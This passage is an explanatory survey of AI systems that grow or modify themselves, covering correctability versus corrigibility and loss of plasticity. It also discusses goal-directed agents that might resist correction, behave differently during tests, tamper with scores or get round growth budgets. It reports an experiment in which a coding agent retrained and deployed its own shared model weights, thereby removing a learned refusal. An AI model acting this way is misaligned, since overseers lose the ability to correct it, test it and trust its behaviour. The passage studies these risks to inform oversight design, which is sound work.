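The main difference is that a developer's release has a date and a version number, so staff can schedule tests before the release, keep the old version running until the new one passes, and record which version produced each result. They can do none of this when a change is unannounced. Suppose the hospital's software recalls 5% of women for further tests during the first half of a month, then adds an adapter and recalls 9% during the second half. If each half has the same number of women, the monthly report will show 7%, a rate that describes neither version.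 Staff would need the date of the change to know where to divide the data.

Systems that grow while in use can also produce many more versions. If a developer releases four updates a year to 1,000 hospitals, it has four versions to test, and each test is relevant to every hospital. If the software at each hospital instead grows four times a year in response to local data, there could be 4,000 versions a year. Most would run at only one hospital, so testing one would provide much less evidence about the others.

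These differences don't apply to every case. Shire and Kim studied companies whose model changes at times they didn't schedule, and an AI developer's customers can be in this position even when the developer has a careful release process. Weights that keep changing while a system is in use create the same difficulty, even if the system adds no components. Adding a component happens at a definite moment, so software can easily record it and give the result a new version number, whereas gradual weight changes have no natural point at which one version ends and the next begins.

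## Whether a system that has changed itself can still be corrected

An overseer who finds a fault in a system can restore an earlier version or train the system on corrected examples. Restoring works only if a saved version lacks the fault and the right answers haven't changed since it was saved. Otherwise, the system has to learn something new.

A system is correctable to the extent that corrective training still changes its behaviour beyond the training examples. Suppose radiologists discover that the hospital's software often misses a faint kind of cancer, and they train it on 200 corrected examples. The correction has worked if the software then recognises this cancer in new patients, not just in those 200 images.

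A system that behaves well today can't necessarily be corrected. For example, software that reads current images accurately might be unable to learn a new screening guideline, and testing its accuracy on those images wouldn't reveal this.

### Correctability and corrigibility

Correctability also differs from corrigibility, which concerns how a system responds to attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even if it has incentives to resist. They set four conditions:

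- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

Soares and colleagues described the AI systems of 2015 as "correctable" because programmers could stop them and change them however they liked. That is a claim about access. The hospital's engineers could have full access to software that never resists them and still find that corrective training changes very little. A planning agent might learn easily from corrections but try to avoid them.

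In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) mathematically define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its actions, and prove that this equals the environment's power to influence the agent. An overseer who gives feedback is part of that environment, so feedback can't correct a system with no plasticity. But plasticity alone isn't enough, because misleading data can influence a plastic system just as corrections can.

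### The argument that growth weakens correction

In their position paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of correctability partly to growth in capacity. If a system's capacity grows but the number of corrective examples doesn't, the system may be able to fit those examples as special cases without changing the rest of its behaviour.

For example, suppose a system flags a mammogram when a single measurement is at least 0.9, but it should flag everything above 0.5. A radiologist supplies corrected examples at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the system can only move one threshold (VC dimension 1), it must lower the threshold to 0.6 or less to fit them, so it will also start flagging 0.65 and 0.75. If it can flag four separate ranges (VC dimension 8), it could keep its old range and add a very narrow one around each example. It would then fit all three corrections but still miss 0.65.

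The larger system could just as well extend its old range down to 0.6. Its extra capacity makes the narrow patches possible, but the training method determines which solution it finds. Like the theorem about the reachable set, the argument shows only that a guarantee can fail, and correction may still work in practice.

Wang and colleagues also describe three routes by which a system could make itself harder to correct.

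A system that removes parts to improve its score may lose the ability to represent distinctions that a later correction depends on. If the hospital's software removed the units that separate faint cancers from harmless tissue, it would treat the corrected examples as random exceptions.

A system that can edit its own learning rule might give corrections less importance than its ordinary task. Suppose each correction moves a connection weight by 0.01 × b, where b is the importance the rule gives to corrections. If b falls from 1 to 0.1, the overseer would need 500 corrections, rather than 50, to move the weight by 0.5. Meanwhile, the system's performance on its ordinary task could keep improving.

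An adoption gate can reject a correction even if nothing in the system resists it. Suppose the hospital decides to stop recalling women with a certain low-risk finding, but the gate's held-out labels still follow the old policy. The corrected software would score worse than the old version, so the gate would reject it. Xie partly avoids this by judging changes on the most recent held-out examples, but the hospital would still have to wait for enough labels that follow the new policy.

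A system with a fixed growth rule, like the hospital's, can't edit its learning rule or its gate, so those routes matter mainly for systems that can. The representation route arises when a system has too little capacity, while isolated patches become possible when it has a lot. Growth could therefore relieve the first problem while making the second more likely.

### A small experiment on correction

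Wang and colleagues illustrate the update route with an artificial classification task. They stopped training one learner when the total size of its training steps reached 2.40, and let another continue to 5.76. Accuracy on familiar data hardly differed, at 0.917 and 0.915. They then gave both learners the same limited correction. The improvement on held-out correction data was 0.0050 for the learner that stopped early and 0.0044 for the other.

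They offer this as an illustration of the mechanism, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism is real. The reported spreads are ±0.0039 and ±0.0033, about six times the difference between the two gains. If these are standard deviations across independent runs, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 570 runs of each learner. Comparing the learners run by run might reveal a consistent decline with fewer runs, but the reported averages and spreads don't allow that comparison. The correction also did little for either learner, since accuracy on the correction data was only about 0.63 and 0.62 afterwards.

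Both learners had the same structure throughout. The experiment compares shorter and longer training, so it doesn't test whether adding capacity makes a learner harder to correct.

### Whether larger models are harder to correct

Studies of language models don't consistently show that larger models generalise less from the same training, as we would expect if capacity alone weakened correction. Some show the opposite. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an early experiment that trained models to follow instructions, using 62 datasets. Models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters got better at kinds of task that the training had left out, while models with 8 billion or fewer got worse. One proposed explanation is that the small models used all their capacity on the training tasks, leaving none for generalising.

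The length of training seems to matter too. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The larger ones did better on test data early in fine-tuning, but memorised more when training went on too long.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest support for the position paper. Ji and colleagues trained models to behave safely, then trained them on a small amount of unsafe data. The safe behaviour disappeared faster in larger models, which they explain as a tendency to return to behaviour learned in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. This suggests that corrections to a larger model may not last as well. But the larger models also changed quickly in response to a small dataset, so they were not hard to steer, at least towards unsafe behaviour.

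All of these studies compare models that developers trained separately at different sizes. A model that reached its final size by growing might respond differently.

### How networks lose the ability to learn

There is much better evidence that networks can become harder to teach without growing. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the networks were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden units, and some were worse. In another experiment, smaller networks lost more of their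 ability to learn, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

Inactive units are part of the likely explanation. Training can't change a ReLU unit that outputs 0 for every example, so as more units become inactive, fewer can take part in new learning.

Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by repeatedly replacing the least-used units. Each replacement gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as in a function-preserving addition. In one network, they replaced a unit in the last layer about once every 200 updates. Replacement gives a network fresh units without making it larger. In the picture experiment, a penalty on large weights also preserved the ability to learn, with no structural change.

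Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, they measured how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually became worse at this, and the smaller ones generally declined sooner. By their fitted formula, a model twice as large can train for about 1.77 times as long before the decline begins. The effect was fairly small. It also appeared when three of the smaller models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so it doesn't require sudden changes in the data.

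*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) matches the position paper's concern more closely than the position paper's own experiment does. The researchers compared two stages of the same one-billion-parameter model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The later version was better before fine-tuning, but 2% to 3% worse on some tests afterwards. They didn't find this decline in a seven-billion-parameter model over a similar range.

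However, the smaller model hadn't become resistant to change. Related experiments showed that the longer a model is trained, the more a change of the same size damages its earlier abilities. An overseer might therefore find that a correction works but makes the system worse at other things.

### When growth helps

Growth let the one-unit network learn an example it otherwise couldn't, and Xie's small growing networks lost less of their ability to learn than fixed networks did.

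Kong and Sutton (2026) show in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* that a growing network's ability to keep learning can depend on whether the connections into its older units can still change. Their networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels rearranged in a new way. Fixed networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, while networks that gained one unit per task kept learning well if all their connections could change. When Kong and Sutton froze the connections into older units, the growing networks also declined, probably because they had to keep using features that no longer helped. The networks grew on a schedule, so the benefit didn't depend on the networks directing their own growth. It didn't require endless growth either, since a version that also removed units that seemed inactive kept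 its ability to learn and settled at a stable size.

Freezing old components helps keep earlier test results valid, but it also stops overseers from changing those components later to correct the system.

In *NORACL*, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) describe a network that controls when and where it grows but still needs a signal when each training task ends. It adds neurons to a layer when nearly all the existing ones are doing distinct work and their weights have become too important to earlier tasks to change freely. It protects those tasks by penalizing changes to old weights, with larger penalties for more important weights.

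A simple case shows what this means for correction. Suppose new data alone would move a weight w from 0 to 1, and the network minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½pw²

where p is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + p). If p is 9, the weight moves only to 0.1. New neurons start with no penalty, so in this example a new weight could move all the way to 1. Growth gives the correction something to change, while the old weights that may have caused the fault stay almost where they were.

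Across the tests, this network matched or outperformed fixed networks whose size the researchers had chosen knowing which tasks were coming, and it used 10% to 20% fewer parameters. This supports growth as a way to learn new tasks without losing old ones. But growth may not help an overseer remove an old fault, because the penalty protects old mistakes as well as old skills.

### Two corrections in the hospital

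Suppose a new scanner produces bright specks that the hospital's software mistakes for calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of cancer. If many of the software's units have become inactive, it may learn little from 200 corrected images. A new adapter would add fresh weights that training on those images could change. Since every problem image comes from this scanner, the correction can go in an adapter used only for this scanner.

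Now suppose the software has grown for several years and has twelve adapters, one for each type of scanner. Radiologists find that it misses a faint kind of cancer in images from every type. If the software trains only the adapter that handles each image, 240 corrected examples spread evenly across the scanner types give each adapter 20. If all 240 come from one type, the other eleven adapters don't change. If the software had one trainable component for all scanners, every example would contribute to the same correction.

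The growth trigger could make this worse. If the corrected images look unfamiliar enough, the software might add a thirteenth adapter for them and leave the other twelve unchanged. The correction would then be an isolated exception because of how the software divides up its images, regardless of its total capacity.

The hospital could instead train every adapter on each corrected image, or add a component that processes images from all the scanners. Either repair could change the software's results on any scanner, so the hospital would need to repeat its earlier tests.

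### Reserving capacity for correction

Wang and colleagues propose a plasticity reserve, which is capacity that ordinary training can't use and the overseer keeps for corrections. One option is to reserve part of a LoRA adapter. The adapter's rank, which is the width of its two small tables, limits how complex a change it can make. An engineer could give an adapter a rank of 16, let ordinary training use 12, and keep 4 for corrections.

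The drawback of this reserve is that a quarter of the adapter would usually go unused. Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving enough braking distance between cars. Their paper reports no experiments with a reserve, so it is not yet known how large one should be or how well it would work.

The reserve's location would matter as well as its size. Spare rank inside one of the hospital's twelve adapters couldn't correct a fault that all twelve share. Repeated corrections could also use up a reserve, so the system might need fresh units or another adapter. A growth budget could allow for this. For instance, if the software may have at most five adapters, it could add four on its own, and the radiologists could keep the fifth for corrections.

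### Testing whether correction still works

Wang and colleagues also propose testing correctability directly, by giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Another version checks whether the system can unlearn a chosen behaviour with limited examples and computing. An adoption gate could then reject any change that leaves the system below a minimum level of correctability, even if the change improves accuracy.

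The Vietnamese experiment offers a practical method. The researchers trained a copy of each language model for a fixed time and measured how quickly it improved on held-out text. They then discarded the copy, so the original model did not learn from the test.

The hospital could do the same with 200 corrected images and look at three results. In this invented example, all three versions of the software start with the same accuracy:

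| Version | The 200 corrected images | New images of the same kind | All other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version, before correction | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| March version, after correction | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| June version, after correction | 99% | 55% | 95% |
| September version, after correction | 95% | 80% | 85% |

The June version learned the 200 images best but improved by only 5 percentage points on new images of the same kind, compared with 30 points for the March version. The September version generalised as well as the March version but lost 10 points on other images. An overseer who looked only at the 200 images would wrongly conclude that the June version was the easiest to correct.

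The new images also need to differ from the corrected ones in irrelevant ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned and that further training on secure code realigned it. This suggests that a narrow correction can have a broad effect. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a seemingly immediate recovery in similar experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers removed those differences, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

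*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters all learned such accidental cues, with no clear trend by size. If the hospital's corrected images all came from one clinic and had the same mark in a corner, the software might learn to respond to the mark. The new images should therefore come from other clinics too.

Recent training can also distort the result. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that models did better on Vietnamese just after training on English than just after training on Japanese, and that such differences often hid the small decline they were looking for. They therefore compared only measurements taken after training on languages with similar effects. A hospital could likewise run the test at the same point in each update cycle.

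The available measures of a system's internal condition aren't reliable enough to replace a trial correction, although checking them would take less work. Kong and Sutton found that in the networks that grew without pruning, the share of inactive units kept rising while the networks continued to learn well. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked inactive units, the average size of the weights, and patterns of attention, and none consistently matched the decline in learning.

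Trial corrections need computing time for every new version, but not new labels. Radiologists could label one set of images for use with every version at every hospital, provided that no version in service ever trains on them. The result would apply only to faults like the one tested, so a hospital would need a separate set for each kind of correction it expects to make.

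## Growth by a fixed rule and growth chosen to serve a goal

A trial correction is informative only if the system behaves the same way in the trial as it would at other times. This is a reasonable assumption for the hospital's software, which adds an adapter when a novelty score passes a threshold and has no information about who is testing it or why. The assumption is weaker for an AI agent (here, a program that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal). If the agent expected a correction to make its goal harder to reach, it would have a reason to behave differently during the trial.

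Much of the older literature on self-modifying AI is about agents that choose changes to themselves to serve a goal. Its arguments apply to a growing network only if something in the system chooses growth for an expected benefit.

### The same adapter, added for different reasons

Suppose two hospitals each find a new adapter in their software. At one, the software added it because a novelty score of 1.8 passed a threshold of 1. At the other, an AI agent assigned to keep the image reader accurate added it. The agent had noticed that recalls had risen, considered several remedies and expected an adapter to work best. The two adapters could be identical, including their weights, so an overseer can tell the systems apart only by asking what each would have done in other circumstances.

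The most useful test for telling the two kinds of growth apart is to block the growth. If the first hospital turns off the function that adds adapters, the novelty score stays above its threshold and nothing else happens. If the second hospital does the same, its agent might retrain the existing weights, write a script to adjust the contrast of the new images, or ask the staff to turn the function back on.

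An overseer could also change what the system has reason to expect. Suppose the maintenance log records that adapters of this type failed on the same scanner elsewhere. The threshold rule would add one anyway because it doesn't use the log, while an agent that read the log would probably try something else. As a similar test, the overseer could tell the system that staff will remove any new component they find. Only a system that considers consequences could respond by growing less or by making its growth harder to find.

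None of these tests is conclusive. Ordinary training can also get round an obstacle. If Xie's SoftModel couldn't add units, training would still adjust its existing weights, which might fit some of the new data. Its designer could have listed that route in advance, but nobody could list everything an agent with access to a server might try. An agent blocked from adding structure can also look like a fixed rule, either because it has no other tools or because it recognises the test and holds back.

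### Hard cases

A fixed rule can check whether growth helps without pursuing a goal in this sense. *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (2026) describes a network for decoding brain recordings that can widen one layer every five passes through its training data. The method fits new units to the remaining error and searches for the best strength for adding them. It skips the addition if that strength is zero, and it stops widening the layer at a preset width. *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much error arises between each pair of neighbouring layers, inserts a layer where the estimate is largest, and repeats this as long as results on held-out data improve. Both methods respond to the results of growth, but neither tries a different remedy when growth fails.

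A learned growth rule is harder to classify. Suppose researchers train thousands of small networks with different growth rules and keep the rule whose networks end up most accurate. That rule might be "add an adapter when the z-score passes 1.3 and the error has been flat for 200 steps". The researchers selected it because it led to accurate networks, but the rule contains no estimate of how growth will affect accuracy, and it would trigger no other action if they blocked growth.

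Plants bend towards light because bending helped their ancestors survive. Biologists call this a tropism. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies the word to AI and argues that a system with tropisms is not equivalent to an agent with a "will". It also argues that tendencies usually attributed to agents, such as gathering resources, can arise as tropisms. A learned growth rule could therefore add capacity at every opportunity without any plan for using it.

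Suppose the researchers instead train a controller to predict the benefit of each action. For a new scanner, it predicts a gain of 4 points from adding an adapter, 3 from retraining the weights and 0 from doing nothing. It chooses the adapter, and if someone blocks that, it retrains. By the blocking test, this controller is goal-directed, but an engineer can still list all three things it might do. It would become harder to oversee as it gained more actions and predicted further ahead. Both rules were learned, so an overseer has to examine how the finished rule works as well as how it came about.

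doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a real system that combines structural growth with choice. The company placed an AI agent inside another network's training run. The agent looks for what the network is failing to learn, then changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture. Its structural additions are "code layers", small programs that it writes and inserts into the network. In one experiment, a network could solve classical algorithm problems at the input sizes it had trained on but did badly at sizes in between. Code layers raised its accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%.

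The network in that experiment didn't choose to grow, just as a network doesn't when an engineer enlarges it. In another experiment, however, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash modified itself. It used a code layer that read the model's internal activity to raise its accuracy on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%. People set the goal, and the model worked out what to add to reach it. This is the kind of self-modification the older theories are about, and it also adds structure.

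### Why an agent might choose to grow

Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential argument that agents would have reasons to expand. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems converge on a design, derived from John von Neumann's work in economics, in which a rational agent rates possible outcomes with a utility function and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro concluded that such systems would have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) added that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification.

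Extra network capacity is a resource, so the argument implies that an agent has a reason to grow whatever its final goal is. But the drive towards efficiency also gives it a reason to stop. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 units of utility and the computing for each adapter reduces utility by 4 units. If the first adapter raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, the agent should add it, because the expected gain of 10 units exceeds the loss of 4. If a second would raise the chance only to 92%, the agent should leave it out, because the gain would be only 2 units. A fixed rule that doesn't make this comparison could keep adding components long after the utility lost to computing had exceeded the benefit. However, the agent loses its reason to stop if computing doesn't reduce its utility or if its goal has no point at which more success stops being useful.

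Omohundro assumes that a system has something like a utility function, acts roughly like a rational economic agent, and can change itself to serve its goal. The hospital's threshold rule meets none of these conditions. Drexler argues that even some goal-seeking systems have goals that give them no reason to acquire resources or resist interference, and that a system can provide broad services while each part has only a limited goal.

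### An agent that changes itself only after a proof

Omohundro's argument doesn't explain how an agent would know that a change to itself was an improvement. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* proposes a strict test, which is a mathematical proof. The machine's initial software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function. The machine searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would be more useful than continuing to search, and makes the rewrite once it finds one. Schmidhuber shows that each such change is globally optimal, because the proof has already established that waiting for a better one would be less useful.

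A Gödel machine would therefore add a component only after proving that the addition was worthwhile. This proof requirement is a very demanding adoption gate, but it is part of the software that the machine may rewrite. According to a summary in *2006* (2007), the machine may even destroy its proof searcher if it has proved that doing so increases utility.

The guarantee depends on the axioms being accurate. If they described images from the hospital's old scanner, a valid proof could justify adding an adapter that failed on images from the new one. The utility function also has to capture what people want, because the proof is only about that function.

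Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also creates a logical difficulty. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent can't use its axioms to prove, in general, that a successor relying on the same axioms will prove only true statements. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that if the agent's method of reasoning about successors is too powerful, it leads to inconsistencies and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while a method that is too weak prevents the agent from approving obviously good ones.

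### When an agent would keep its goal

An agent could follow its goal faithfully and still change itself in ways its designers would regret. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) examines this with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. Its agents are modelled on AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. The environment can read the agent's code but can't alter it.

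Suppose an agent is offered an extremely high reward for turning itself into a simpleton that always takes the same default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility would accept if the reward really exceeded anything else it could obtain. Becoming incapable would then be a successful plan by the agent's own standard, but the agent would do very badly if it was wrong about the offer.

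A companion paper by the same researchers, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considers agents that can alter their own inputs through what it calls a delusion box. Suppose an agent tries to maximise a reward signal between 0 and 1. It believes with probability P that it has found such a box, and it expects an average reward of r from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

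P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, that happens once the agent is two-thirds sure. Of the four kinds of agent in the paper, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids using the box constantly.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, a reward-seeking agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. Their detailed argument covers a special case in which the code can only stay the same or become that of a simpleton agent. An agent that valued its original code for its own sake would resist correction, but it would also refuse to grow, since either would change the code. The theory therefore does not predict that agents will expand in general.

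Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would change its own goal. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose utility one move later counts for 0.9 as much as utility now, so a score of 1 on every move adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Good play earns an average of 0.6 per move, or 6 in total. After changing its goal, the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per move by the original standard, or 1 in total. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

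| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of changing its goal | Value of keeping its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent has no preference about whether its goal changes, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function.

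The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification to itself would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. The model leaves out changes that others make to the agent. These assumptions matter for growth because a new component's eventual behaviour depends on data it hasn't yet seen. An agent that added a component to its own network might be no better than its overseers at predicting what the component would learn. It would then resemble the ignorant agent in the table, even if it was built to preserve its goal.

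The agent in the theorem also has no reason to grow, because it already acts optimally with unlimited computing and can't improve by adding capacity. Real agents are limited, so growth can help them and the theorem doesn't settle whether that growth is safe.

An agent that keeps its goal can still be unsafe. If the designers specified the utility function badly and tried to replace it, the realistic agent would resist. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent that learns its utility function as it goes would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning it. It could lose its correctability on purpose, whereas the networks in the plasticity experiments lost theirs as a side effect of training.

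Even capable agents may not always preserve their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent might benefit from changing its goals if others can partly observe them. For example, an agent that visibly valued keeping promises for its own sake might get better bargains than one that valued it only as a means to other goals.

None of this describes the hospital's threshold rule. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, even when it changes how a system responds to a given situation, because the system still follows one policy that maps its whole history to its next action. By the same reasoning, software that adds adapters under a fixed rule follows one policy throughout, and adding an adapter is part of that policy. The theorems give no reason to think that the software will protect its goal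 or that it won't cause harm.

### Whether anyone needs self-modifying agents

Drexler expects AI to speed up the improvement of AI through research and development. Many specialised systems would each do part of the work, such as proposing designs, running experiments or testing products, and people could guide and monitor the process from outside. New abilities would arrive as new products, so no single agent would need to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks strongly self-modifying agents would become easier to build but would "lose their instrumental value". They would most likely appear in a world that already had superintelligent AI services.

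Researchers have since built several agents that modify themselves. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which replaces the proof Schmidhuber required with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which produces modified versions of itself. The system tests these versions on coding tasks and keeps an archive from which it chooses the parents of later versions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the design so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements.

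| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | Agent can rewrite it | Agent can rewrite it |
| Code that makes the modifications | Agent can rewrite it, since the same coding agent does both jobs | Agent can rewrite it |
| Step that decides what to improve next | Fixed | Agent can rewrite it |
| Choice of which version to modify | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
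| Tests that score each version | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents gave themselves new components, including a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Some of these improvements carried over to other tasks. Agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics were still good at producing better agents for grading Olympiad-level mathematics, and nearly all of this benefit came from the code that makes modifications.

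These results count against a strong reading of Drexler's claim, because researchers built useful self-modifying systems without superintelligent services. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes another example, an agent that edits its entire codebase with no separate program in charge of the changes. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) extends self-editing to a model's weights.

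Drexler's view holds up better on a weaker reading, that much of the benefit may be available without handing over the improvement procedure. The value of a self-modifying agent depends on how it compares with ordinary development, in which engineers use AI tools to improve a product. On coding, hyperagents only matched the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had designed with coding in mind. On other tasks, hyperagents did much better than earlier self-improving systems, but those systems were also competitive when people customised them.

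The systems also look much like the development process Drexler describes. They have an archive of versions, a test that the agent can't edit, and a frozen language model. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen's (2026) survey of the field, concludes that existing studies in general haven't shown it either. If "strongly self-modifying" means an agent that can rewrite its tests and its model as well as its code, the main hyperagent experiments don't qualify.

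Drexler's argument is about what people would have reason to build, but an agent might also modify itself without anyone having planned it.

### A maintenance task that ended in retraining

Irregular, an AI security company, tested this possibility in experiments published in September 2026. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system that used two copies of one language model, both loaded from the same stored weights. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

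The application was supposed to translate plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. It initially scored 0% on held-out requests. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. Irregular didn't mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model.

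The agent traced the wrong outputs to the model that both jobs shared. It then trained that model further and deployed the new version. This also changed the model that would run future copies of the agent.

How often agents proposed fine-tuning depended on the model and the setting. They proposed it more often when they had access to weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, so an agent that proposed retraining often enough to worry an overseer might still fail to do it.

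The change also had effects that the task didn't require. Irregular showed that an updated model could retain sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared weights.

By the tests above, the retraining was a means to an end. The agents chose it less often when they had a clear alternative, whereas a fixed growth rule wouldn't have responded to the alternative. This is the reverse of the test that blocks one route to see whether the system finds another. The agents needn't have valued changing themselves or gaining resources to produce this result, since they had a repair to make and the model they ran on was one of the things they could repair.

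The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is in ordinary use. The researchers had made everything needed for retraining available, and they had invented the query language, so the model couldn't have learned it beforehand. The agent changed only weights and added no structure, so the case is evidence about self-direction but not about growth.

### Which worries need a goal

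Some of the concerns about self-directed growth need only a rule and a stream of data, while others depend on a system that can look for alternatives:

| Worry | Can a fixed growth rule cause it? | What a goal-directed agent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tests no longer describe the system | Yes, with any addition that affects outputs | A reason to behave differently during tests |
| Growth continues after it has stopped helping | Yes, if the rule never weighs benefit against cost | A reason to keep gathering resources for an open-ended goal |
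| Corrections have little general effect | Yes, for example by confining each one to a single adapter | A reason to avoid corrections or undo them |
| The system gets round its growth budget | Only through a programming error | A search for other ways to get the same benefit |
| The system tampers with its score or adoption gate | Only if the rule already allows it to edit them | A reason to tamper whenever that is easier than improving |

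This difference matters when choosing safeguards. If the hospital sets a growth budget of five adapters for its threshold software, the software stops at five, and the worst likely result is that it reads a sixth scanner's images badly. An agent with the same budget and a goal of high accuracy might merge two adapters to make room for another, retrain the original weights, or move part of the work to a program that the budget doesn't count. Each could be sensible engineering, but the budget limits only one of the agent's ways to improve accuracy. The hospital would also need to limit what the agent can access, such as the stored weights and the tools for deploying a new version.

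Irregular's retraining suggests that an agent can cause every problem in the table without adding any units to a network, so watching for structural growth is a poor defence against goal-directed self-modification. A fixed rule that grows a network can cause the first three problems without having a goal. Evidence that a system has no goals is therefore a good reason to worry less about evasion, but the tests are still needed after an adapter appears.

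## Testing, approving and recording changes from outside the system

Nobody can test a component before it exists, so the process for checking it has to be ready before the system adds it. If the hospital's software adds an adapter at midnight, someone needs to find out, decide whether patients should depend on it, and be able to remove it.

### What an overseer would need

The most basic need is a record of every structural change. It should give the date, the component, its place in the network, the reading that triggered growth, and the resulting version number. The date lets staff separate a month's recall figures into those from before and after the change. The readings help them judge the trigger's threshold, which may be too low if most additions followed readings barely above it. The record should also list additions that the software tried and rejected, since each attempt used the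 held-out data. A record doesn't show whether a change did harm, and it is poor evidence if the system can edit it.

An overseer also needs a count of capacity. The total number of parameters is a start, but it doesn't show what an addition lets the software do. If the software has 10 million parameters, an adapter with 100,000 more raises the total by 1%. Letting the software read each patient's age might add only 64 weights, one for each unit in the first layer, yet the software could then treat older and younger women differently. The count should therefore list inputs, outputs and components separately, though even then it only approximates what the system could learn.

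A growth budget turns the count into a limit. It stops runaway growth and caps the number of components that anyone has to test, but even the first addition within the budget can be a bad one. Budgets can also have loopholes. Xie added two rules to SoftModel after its logs showed that they were missing. One stops an unrelated settings change from erasing existing limits. The other counts everything that a growth step adds toward the budget, including any extra widening that the software does automatically.

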